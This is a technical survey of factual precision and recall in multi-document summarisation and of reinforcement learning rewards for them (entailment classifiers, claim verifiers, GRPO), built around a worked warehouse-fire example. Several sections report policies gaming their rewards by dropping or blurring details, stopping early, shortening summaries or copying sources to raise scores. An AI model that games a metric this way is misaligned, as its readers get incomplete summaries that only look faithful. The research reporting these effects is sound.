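# Precision and recall of facts in multi-document summarisation under reinforcement learning

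## What do precision and recall of facts mean for a summary of several sources?

Multi-document summarisation means writing one summary of several texts on the same event or question, as an editor does when she condenses three reports of an accident into one item. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this too, but they can leave out important facts or add facts that the sources do not support. Factual recall measures what share of the important facts in the sources the summary includes, and factual precision measures what share of the summary's facts the sources support. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it writes, can use these measures to reduce both kinds of error.

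Both failures are common, and reducing one can worsen the other. In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2024) had five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, summarise sets of news articles and sets of conversations. Hallucinations, meaning content that the documents do not support, made up as much as 45% of the news summaries and 75% of the conversation summaries. The fixes they tried removed at most seven percentage points of hallucinated content, and the summaries lost up to 6% of their relevant information as a result.

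### The usual data

Researchers train and test summarisers on collections that pair source texts with a human summary. The usual collection for news is Multi-News. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-News*, assembled it from newser.com, a site whose editors summarise each story and link to the articles they used. It holds 56,216 summaries of about 260 words, each with two to ten source articles. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.7 articles per summary, and more than half of the training summaries (23,894 of 44,972) have only two.

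In one example from the collection, three articles cover the arrest in Vancouver of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei. Two report the arrest outright and the third implies it. Only one mentions that the United States wanted her extradited, and only one gives the Chinese government's reaction. A good summary reports the arrest once and includes the two facts that appear in only one article each. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-document Summarization with Maximal Marginal Relevance-guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same sentence can appear in several documents, and that a summariser designed for single articles then tends to repeat itself.

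The other common collection, *Multi-XScience* (Lu, Dong and Charlin, 2020), uses paragraphs from the related-work sections of scientific papers as target summaries. The sources are the paper's abstract and the abstracts of the works it cites, about 4.4 on average. The targets are short, at 116 words, and 42% of their words do not occur in the source abstracts, compared with 18% for Multi-News.

In both collections, the human summaries contain facts that the sources lack. Two doctoral students compared 25 Multi-XScience paragraphs with their source abstracts and gave an average score of 2.82 on a four-point scale, where 3 means that the abstracts cover between half and three quarters of the facts. In *Multi-News+*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024) had five instances of the model GPT-3.5 vote on whether each Multi-News article was relevant to its summary. The vote marked 27,052 of 153,091 articles,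 about 18%, as irrelevant. Some of these were stray web text, such as notices from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. This left 379 summaries with no relevant source, and a human check confirmed 356 of those cases.

### Claims, key facts and the scores

To count facts, an evaluator first splits the summary into claims. A claim is a short statement of one piece of information, which *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) calls an atomic unit. The sentence "A fire on Tuesday killed 12 people" makes two claims, that there was a fire on Tuesday and that it killed 12 people. A claim is supported if it follows from the source text, and *FACTCORRECTOR* counts one passage that supports it beyond dispute as enough. The evaluator also needs a list of key facts, or nuggets, which are the pieces of information in the sources that a reader could expect to find in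 the summary.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define the two scores as plain fractions. For a summary of given sources they read:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims in the summary}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary states}}{\text{all key facts on the list}}$$

The two divisors behave differently. A writer can raise precision by deleting doubtful claims, since the divisor shrinks with them. The divisor of recall is fixed, so only more key facts can raise it. F1, the harmonic mean, combines the two:

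$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. A summary with a single supported claim that covers one of six key facts has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.17. The ordinary average is 0.58, which would make the summary seem reasonably good, while F1 is 0.29.

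Some evaluators measure recall without a list of key facts. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by a target number K and cap the result at 1. If K is six, any six supported claims give full recall, whatever they are about. Using a list takes more work, because someone or something has to choose the key facts, but only a list can show that a particular fact is missing.

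Jafari and colleagues applied the list-based scores to six language models on three sets of writing tasks. All six had higher precision than recall on biographies and on a mixed set called LongForm, but three had higher recall on the third set, LongFact. The models wrote without any sources, so their scores don't indicate how well summarisers perform. The researchers computed F1 for each text and then averaged it. For summaries too, an F1 averaged this way can differ from the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall. On LongForm, for example, GPT-4o-mini had an average precision of 33.4%, an average recall of 7.2% and an average F1 of 8.6%, but the harmonic mean of the first two figures is 11.8%.

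### A worked example: the warehouse fire

Take an invented case in which three sources report a warehouse fire on Tuesday.

- Source A, a news report, puts the death toll at 12 and mentions that the owner had to pay a fine last year.
- Source B, another news report, repeats A's toll and adds the evacuation of 300 people.
- Source C, a later statement from the city, puts the toll at 15 and describes the cause as under investigation.

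The list has six key facts: the Tuesday fire, the toll of 12, the toll of 15, the fine, the evacuation and the investigation. Choosing to include both tolls assumes that readers should learn that the sources disagree.

Summary 1 is one sentence: a warehouse fire on Tuesday killed 12 people. Summary 2 makes eight claims. Five are key facts, covering everything on the list except the toll of 15. The other three are inventions: that the warehouse stored paint, that the fire began at night and that the owner has left the country. Summary 3 makes six claims. It includes the fire, the toll of 12 (citing the news reports), the toll of 15 (citing the city), the evacuation and the investigation. Its sixth claim, that the owner went to jail last year, is a distortion.

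| | Claims | Supported claims | Key facts stated | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Summary 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Summary 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Ranking by precision alone would put Summary 1 first, although it omits the city's figure, the evacuation and the investigation. Summaries 2 and 3 have the same recall, so recall alone can't rank one above the other. F1 is highest for Summary 3 and lowest for Summary 1, and most readers would probably agree with that ranking.

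The distortion in Summary 3 lowers precision because "jailed" is an unsupported claim, and it lowers recall because that claim replaces the fine. The inventions in Summary 2 lower only precision. The scores don't reflect how much harm an error could do. A false report that a real person went to jail is far more serious than a wrong guess about paint, yet each counts as one unsupported claim.

### Supported claims and true claims

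Precision measures whether the sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If 15 people died in the fire, the toll in Summary 1 is false, but it does not lower precision because Sources A and B support it. A true claim that a model adds from memory can lower precision. Even if the warehouse did store paint, that claim counts against Summary 2 because no source mentions it.

That is the usual convention for summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across several kinds of task, treats a statement in a summary as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the input, even when it is factually correct. It also separates intrinsic errors, where a model garbles something in the input, from extrinsic ones, where it adds something nobody could infer from the input. The jailed owner is an intrinsic error and the paint an extrinsic one. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality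 of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) instead trains a summariser on a classifier's estimate of whether its content is factual. The usual convention is more practical for scoring because the evaluator can check every claim against the sources, whereas the truth about a fire two days ago may not be available to anyone yet.

A fact that one source doesn't support may be supported by another, so having several sources changes which facts in a summary count as supported. *MiRANews* (2021) reports that in some single-article collections, up to 36% of the facts in the human summaries are unfaithful to the article. Adding other outlets' articles on the same event gave better grounding to more than 27% of the facts in the reference summaries.

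More sources also bring contradictions, which the simple definitions do not cover. Jafari and colleagues give each claim exactly one of three labels: supported, contradicted or not supported. The claim that 12 people died fits two of these labels, since A and B support it and C contradicts it. The table above counts a claim as supported if at least one passage supports it, so either death toll is counted as supported, whether or not the summary attributes it to a source.

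### Why imitation leaves both errors unpunished

The obvious way to teach a model to summarise is supervised fine-tuning on human summaries. The model reads the sources and predicts the human summary, called the reference, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to make each reference token more probable.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Suppose the reference reads "15 people died". At the number, the model gives "15" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. At the last word, it gives "died" 0.6 and "perished" 0.4. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference token, so it is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, in both places, even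 though writing "perished" would be harmless and writing "50" would more than triple the reported death toll.

For a related reason, fine-tuning also fails to correct omissions. The model predicts each token given the correct preceding words and never trains on its own summaries, so it is never corrected for writing one that stops before the evacuation. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which trains a model to summarise long documents with pictures, likewise describes fine-tuning as imitation that cannot directly optimise a property of the whole summary, such as its coverage of key information.

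Training a model to imitate reference summaries can also reward guessing, because some of them contain facts that the sources lack. For example, a model trained on the 379 Multi-News sets without a relevant source learns to write news items that its sources don't support.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) measured how often summaries of single articles were supported by the article. They used XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentence serves as the summary. Earlier work had found that only 20% of those sentences follow from the rest of the article. Human raters checked 100 summaries from each method and found that 24% of the BBC's own sentences were fully attributable to the article, as were 27% of the summaries from a model trained to imitate them. When the researchers used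 a classifier to remove training summaries that did not follow from their articles and trained by imitation again, the share was 31%, within the margin of error of the previous result. A model trained with the same classifier's output as a reward reached 57%.

This is good evidence that the classifier works better as a reward than as a filter, but it is a weaker test of imitation on clean data. The filter kept 60% of the training summaries, three times the share that the earlier human check had found sound, so the "clean" set must still have contained many unsupported facts.

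### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given the sources and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In each training step, the policy samples one or more complete summaries, a scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring summaries more probable and those of low-scoring ones less probable. The scorer can be any procedure that returns a number, including one that computes factual F1. In the set-up of Roit and colleagues, the classifier's reward was zero for every token except the last, which received the score for the whole summary.

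The idea is older than today's language models. In 2020, Mao and colleagues trained a system to summarise sets of news articles, using ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a human reference. Their system copied whole sentences, so it had little chance to invent anything. Word overlap is a poor guide to facts when a model writes its own sentences. For example, "12 people died" and "15 people died" share two of their three words but give different death tolls.

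*What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook (Verma, 2026), distinguishes between rewards from a learned judge of human preferences and rewards from a program such as a unit test or an F1 calculation. Training against a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Factual F1 falls between the two kinds of reward, because a program calculates the score, but usually from another language model's labels of which claims are supported.

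A policy that chases a score without restraint can drift into text that no person would want. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward for a summary y of a text x as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the score, π the policy, π_start the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as probable as it was at the start and β is 0.04, the penalty takes away 0.09. On average over the policy's own samples, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and practitioners speak of a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give it two purposes. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not settle on one kind of output, and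 it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the judge learned to judge.

The strength of the penalty matters. Roit and colleagues trained one model with a penalty weight of 0.1 and another with 0.2. The classifier accepted 95% of the first model's summaries and 83% of the second's, compared with 64% for plain imitation. The second model's wording was closer to the human references. The two runs also differed in how randomly they sampled, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the penalty.

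### GRPO on the three summaries

A raw score means little by itself, because some sets of sources are easier to summarise than others. An F1 of 0.71 may be poor for two short articles that agree and excellent for ten that do not. Older methods train a second model to predict the score that the policy should expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped that second model, which is typically about as large as the policy, and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares each with the rest. The result is the output's advantage:

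$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If the three summaries of the warehouse fire form one such group and F1 is the reward, the scores are 0.500, 0.714 and 0.833, with a mean of 0.683 and a standard deviation of 0.138. Summary 1 gets (0.500 − 0.683) / 0.138 = −1.32, Summary 2 gets +0.23 and Summary 3 gets +1.09. The update makes Summary 1 less probable, Summary 2 slightly more probable and Summary 3 a good deal more probable.

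Every token of a summary receives the summary's advantage. The three invented claims in Summary 2 therefore become more probable along with its five facts, and the probability of the claim that the owner was jailed rises even more. A single update does not distinguish inventions from facts. Training corrects this over many groups, as summaries with an invention keep scoring below otherwise similar summaries without it.

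A summary's advantage also depends on the other summaries in its group. If a flawless summary that states all six key facts and nothing else replaces Summary 1, the mean rises to 0.849, and the advantages become −1.15 for Summary 2, −0.14 for Summary 3 and +1.29 for the new summary. The update now makes Summary 3 less likely, even though its text has not changed. If all the summaries in a group score the same, the numerators are zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Because of this dependence, practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per input than other methods need, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples per input.

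GRPO also limits how much a token can contribute once its probability has moved outside a narrow band around its value at sampling time, and it adds a KL penalty to the training loss, not the reward. In the small controlled experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were rare and came only at the end, although the penalty there tied the policy to its own recent snapshot, not to a starting model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit into memory.

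Researchers also disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two summaries score 0.83 and another 0.82. The standard deviation is then only 0.0047, and the lowest scorer gets an advantage of −1.41, a larger penalty than Summary 1 received for leaving out four of six key facts. The gap of 0.01 could come from a single mistake by the verifier, the model or program that decides whether a claim is supported. Without the division, the lowest scorer's advantage is −0.007. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two successors. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO changes which groups take part in the update. Aryabhata 2 also leaves out the division. Li and colleagues keep it in their training on Multi-News and Multi-XScience, as does *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents on a sum of precision and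 recall. In both, a small scoring error can therefore still cause a large correction.

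## How does a reward check that a summary's claims are supported?

To reward precision, a trainer has to check every summary the policy samples. Usually, a language model splits the summary into claims, a search finds the source passages that bear on each claim, a verifier labels the claim as supported or unsupported, and a program calculates precision from the labels. Researchers developed most of this procedure to check biographies and answers that models write from memory against Wikipedia or the web. For a summariser, the search only has to cover the source documents.

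### Splitting a summary into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the approach that later checks follow. It had three systems write short biographies, split each biography into claims, which it called atomic facts, and scored the biography by the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because ChatGPT's contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%.

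The score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Wikipedia's articles on people come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. The three reports of the warehouse fire break the third, since A and B overlap on the death toll and C conflicts with both.

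SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two steps. One rewrites vague references, so that "he" becomes a name, and the other drops claims that seem irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that both methods still extract far too many claims. SAFE's output included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states with the details needed to identify them. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step. Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 93% of judgements.

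| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All atomic facts | All atomic facts, less those that fail a relevance check | Verifiable events and states only |
| Pronouns and vague references | Stay as they are | Separate rewriting step | Replaced during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Result | Precision | F1 with a target number of claims | F1 with a target number of claims |

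Later work builds on VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the original procedure with GPT-5.

The precision score depends on how finely a method splits the text into claims. SAFE split one statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If all four count as supported and the text makes one other claim, which is false, precision is 4/5. If the statement is treated as a single claim, precision is 1/2.

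Coarser claims also increase the penalty for a partial error. "A fire on Tuesday killed 50 people" contains two atomic facts, and the sources support only one. VeriScore would probably keep the sentence as a single claim about one event, and the whole claim would fail because every part needs support.

News summaries contain few opinions or figures of speech, so VeriScore's filter matters less for them than its treatment of pronouns. FActScore would extract "he had to pay a fine last year" without identifying "he". When there are several sources, a passage about a different man can appear to support that claim.

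### Finding evidence and judging it

VeriScore uses each claim as a search query, and a language model judges the claim from the results. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims the same way. The annotators found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive, the last mostly because no search result covered some part of the claim. Since contradictions were rare, VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. A claim therefore gets the same penalty whether the search missed the right passage or the model invented the claim. A claim also counts as unsupported if one result supports it and another contradicts it, so both death tolls in the warehouse example would fail.

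Min and colleagues automated FActScore with language models and reported an error of less than 2%. That figure is for a system's average score over many biographies, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts ten claims out of a thousand and wrongly rejects ten others. The average is right, but as many as 20 summaries get a wrong score. These errors hardly matter when ranking systems, but they matter in GRPO because its update compares individual summaries within a group.

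Checking claim by claim also takes many calls to a language model. Summary 2 of the warehouse fire makes eight claims, so it needs one call to split it into claims and eight to verify them. At 64 samples per input, the number that Shao and colleagues used for GRPO, that comes to 576 calls for a single set of sources. Human checking would be too expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and at that rate the same 64 summaries would cost $256.

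### One score for the whole summary

A textual entailment classifier can verify a summary with less compute. It reads the source and the summary once and returns a single probability that the summary follows from the source. Textual entailment, or natural language inference (NLI), is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Large public datasets of labelled pairs made these classifiers available long before language models could check facts when prompted.

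Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used an entailment classifier as a reward for summaries of single news articles. They used the human reference summary as the premise because the full article worked less well. This was probably because the classifier had trained only on short premises. A summary could therefore repeat an unsupported fact from the reference and still pass the check. Very short sentences received misleadingly high scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the score by the summary's length divided by the reference's. As written, the formula has no upper limit, and a summary twice as long as the reference doubles its reward. The average entailment score rose only slightly, from 27.2% to 29.0%.

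By 2023 classifiers could handle a whole article. Roit and colleagues, whose entailment reward had worked so much better than imitation, scored a summary y of an article x by

$$r(x,y) = \log \Pr(\text{entailment} \mid x, y)$$

The logarithm makes the penalty for a clear failure very large. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.61.

To see what the policy learned, the researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by writing that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". With the weaker KL penalty, the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words, although raters found that these summaries covered the important points better than those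 of a model trained only by imitation. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, raised its reward by shortening its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

The classifier was also far more lenient than people. It accepted 95% of the summaries, while raters found only 57% of them fully attributable. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected, and in 28 the fault was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, which was true but not mentioned in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it drew on facts from its own training data. A policy trained with this classifier as its reward cannot learn to avoid the additions that the classifier accepts.

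XSum summaries are a single sentence, so a single verdict suits them. A summary of several documents makes many claims, and under strict entailment one unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole summary. Summary 3 of the warehouse fire has one unsupported claim out of six and Summary 2 has three out of eight, yet the correct verdict on both is "not entailed". Their claim-level precision differs, at 0.83 for Summary 3 and 0.63 for Summary 2. Roit and colleagues mention one earlier attempt with several documents, in which Pang and colleagues (2021) labelled their own multi-document data to train the classifier and needed a second reward to keep training stable.

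Some recent training methods use a large language model to grade the whole summary instead. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a model that summarises conversations. Faithfulness counts for 20% of the judge's grade, and coverage, inference and conciseness make up the rest. The grade is one of four parts of the reward, along with two measures of similarity to a reference summary and one of length. If all four parts run from 0 to 1, faithfulness makes up about 7% of the total. Mei and colleagues split summaries into claims and check each one only when they evaluate the finished model.

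### Combining two weak checkers

If every checker that takes little compute makes mistakes, a trainer can use several and keep only the verdicts on which they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) did this with two such metrics in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. SBERTScore measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to those of the source. SummaC, an entailment metric, splits both texts into smaller units and compares those.

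For each source document, the model writes two very similar summaries, for example the two most probable ones that its search procedure finds. SBERTScore and SummaC each score both summaries. If the same summary scores higher on both metrics, the pair goes into the training set with that summary labelled as the better one. Otherwise the pair is discarded. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the better summary of each pair more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Only the order of the scores matters, so the two metrics don't have to be weighted against each other.

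The benefit of filtering depends on the two metrics making different mistakes. Suppose each picks the wrong summary in 25% of pairs, independently of the other. They then disagree on 37.5% of pairs, which the filter removes, and are both wrong on 6.25%, so 10% of the remaining pairs have wrong labels. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree and the filter removes nothing. In the experiments, it removed between 27% and 37% of pairs.

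The table gives AlignScore results on XSum for pairs made from the two most probable summaries. AlignScore is another automatic metric of factual consistency.

| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both | Both, disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
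| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

BART, an older model, gained almost 25 points and caught up with models many times its size. GPT-J gained about 11 points, while LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.6 points or less. Training with both metrics beat the untrained model in every comparison, but training with either metric alone did not always do so. The filter helped three of the four models on this dataset, but it slightly lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts.

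These scores probably overstate the method's benefit, because AlignScore is also an entailment metric and may miss some of the same errors as SummaC. When Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge overall quality, it rated the summaries from before this training higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly because they contained more detail. The trained models wrote more cautious summaries, as Roit's had. The method has also only been tested on one-sentence summaries of single documents.

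### Checking against several sources

With several sources, a trainer can give the verifier all the documents at once or one at a time. In the second case, a summary sentence counts as supported if at least one document supports it. For documents d₁ to dₙ and sentences s₁ to sₘ, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i}\, M(d_i, s_j)$$

where M is 1 if the verifier finds the sentence supported by that document and 0 if it does not.

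Checking a sentence against one source at a time fails when the sentence draws on two documents. In "Firefighters evacuated 300 people, and the cause is under investigation", Source B supports the first half and Source C the second, so neither supports the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into claims solves this problem, since each claim has its own source. Splitting doesn't help with "the city's death toll is three higher than the one in the news reports", because that is a single claim. The sources do support it, but a verifier can only confirm it by reading A or B together with C.

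Pooling the documents allows for such claims but makes the verifier's task harder. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) compared checking against all the documents together with checking against one at a time, using eight collections of long summaries that humans had already checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the verifier's accuracy on faithful text and its accuracy on unfaithful text, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached 64.1% with all the documents and 63.3% with one document at a time.

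The differences are larger on individual datasets than in the averages. On Multi-News, checking one document at a time was better, at 60.0% against 52.2%. On DiverseSumm, whose summaries bring together ten articles with conflicting information, pooling the documents was better, at 57.4% against 53.0%. That would make sense if DiverseSumm has more claims that need several documents to support them, but the Multi-News sample had only 90 summaries, so the gap there could be partly chance. On both collections of multi-document news, a strong verifier from 2024 did little better than random guessing.

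The order of the pooled documents also affected the verdicts. When Wan and colleagues put the most relevant articles first instead of in random order, accuracy on Multi-News rose by 7.8 points. A reliable verifier would have given the same verdicts in either order. Wan and colleagues recommend checking documents one at a time, which rules out any effect of order but requires more calls as the number of documents grows. Verifying the eight claims of Summary 2 takes eight calls with the sources pooled and 24 with the sources separate.

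### True parts and a false whole

A summary can be false even when every claim in it has a source, because it can combine details from different documents. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a model to write a biography of Dick Hanley from Wikipedia passages. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but 1936 is the birth year of a swimmer and 1970 is the death year of an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%. Checking one document at a time would also miss the error, because each date is supported by the article it came from.

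Chiang and Lee propose D-FActScore as a remedy. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the one Wikipedia article that best fits the group and checks the whole group against that article alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies that three models wrote, each for a name that several people share.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
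|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first score because it copied more sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate. It scored lower on the second because it was worse at distinguishing between the people. An automatic version of D-FActScore gave Llama 86.4%, which means the automatic version detected only about half of the problem that the annotators saw.

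The same error can occur in news summaries whenever the sources mention two similar events. If Source B had added that an earlier fire in the same district injured 40 people, a summary could attribute the 40 injuries to Tuesday's fire. The remedy is harder to apply here because a correct news summary draws on several articles, whereas a biography has one right article. The verifier would have to group passages by event instead of by document. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) calls this kind of merging conflation and includes it among the cases in which it is unclear how to judge a summary sentence.

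A summary can also mislead by falsely linking two facts about the same event. In "Because the owner had to pay a fine last year, the city is investigating the fire", both facts are supported, but no source supports the causal link between them. Chiang and Lee mention this kind of error but leave it to later work.

Even the order of the sentences can imply such a connection. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman who leaves her partner after he is violent and then goes out with another man. If the summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. They made 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent text in the new order.

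They then measured how often each checker scores a correct summary above a shuffled one, where random guessing would get 50%. FActScore got 50.5%, two versions of SummaC got 51.6% and 55.9%, and AlignScore got 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini, which read the whole text without splitting it, was the best existing checker at 64.2%, so checking the whole text at once worked better than checking claim by claim on this kind of error. Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and scores more than eight points above the earlier methods that split the text.

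### How often models fabricate

The hallucination rates of 45% for news and 75% for conversations in *From Single to Multi* are maximums, and they include more than invented claims. The researchers gave five models between two and ten artificial documents, each about 750 words long and built around a known list of points. The models wrote bullet points on one subtopic, and GPT-4o-mini compared these with the expected points. A bullet point that matched no expected point counted as hallucinated, even if the documents fully supported it.

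The researchers then read more than 700 bullet points by hand. Most errors in the news summaries were empty generalities, repetitions or remarks on a different subtopic. Between 9% and 37% of each model's errors distorted a detail, for example by presenting one person's opinion as a general fact. Between 0% and 9% were outright fabrications, which works out from the published percentages to about nine of the 443 errors they classified. A precision reward would catch the fabrications and many of the distortions, but it would miss most of these errors because the sources support them.

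Models did worse when the documents never discussed the requested subtopic. They were told to reply that they had found nothing, but GPT-3.5 still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. These models are old, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error models make than to how often current models make them.

Errors clustered towards the end of the summaries, whatever the number of documents. The first few bullet points partly broke this pattern, because models often opened with a general remark. Min and colleagues had found the same pattern of later errors in biographies, and suggest that models state the best-known facts first and that early errors lead to later ones. A policy can therefore raise its precision by stopping sooner. Keeping only the first five bullet points of the news summaries was the most effective fix in *From Single to Multi*, although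 it raised F1 by at most 2.5 points.

A document's position in the input also affects how faithfully it is summarised. Wan and colleagues found that on four of six collections, summaries were least faithful when they drew on documents in the middle. They also had GPT-4o summarise the same documents in different orders. With about 100 documents per summary, 84.6% of the content was faithful when the most relevant documents came last and 62.7% when they came first. With five Multi-News articles, the figures stayed between 89.0% and 92.2%. They measured faithfulness by running a small verifier, MiniCheck, on each document separately, so the order could not have affected the measurement. But MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was only 63.3%, so the small differences on Multi-News may mean little.

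Asking the model to focus on a particular part of the input helped somewhat. Summarising each document and then merging the summaries made the results less faithful.

### Harmless additions and safe copies

Some unsupported claims do no harm, and readers may even welcome them. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists, mark unsupported passages in 660 summaries of short texts. A passage counted as benign if it was clearly missing from the text but agreed with common knowledge or sound reasoning, unwanted if it contradicted the text or had no basis anywhere, and questionable if people might reasonably disagree about it.

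The annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were clean and which had unwanted content, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.58 when questionable cases counted as a separate class. The ranking of the models also depended on which additions counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted additions counted, with 49% of its summaries affected, and joint seventh when every addition counted, with 84% affected.

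The best automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58% on these summaries. Low accuracy was to be expected, because Bao and colleagues had chosen summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. The harder problem for a trainer is that precision also penalises benign additions. A policy that learns to avoid invented death tolls will also stop writing "Paris, the capital of France" when the sources mention only Paris.

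Copying is the safest strategy under such a reward. Min and colleagues point out that PerplexityAI would have had a perfect FActScore if it had copied from the right Wikipedia page. *Topic-Centric Unsupervised Multi-Document Summarization of Scientific and News Articles* (2020) compared a new system with two older ones and attributed the older systems' good entailment ratings to how much they copied. Training on entailment doesn't have to lead to copying. In Roit and colleagues' experiments, the measure of copied passages' length rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, perhaps because the KL penalty kept the policy close to its original style.

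Still, the score itself does not discourage copying. SummaC checks whether source text entails each summary sentence, and a copied sentence entails itself. A summary that repeats the first paragraph of Source A should therefore score higher than a careful human summary with one detail from outside the sources, even if that paragraph omits both the evacuation and the city's death toll.

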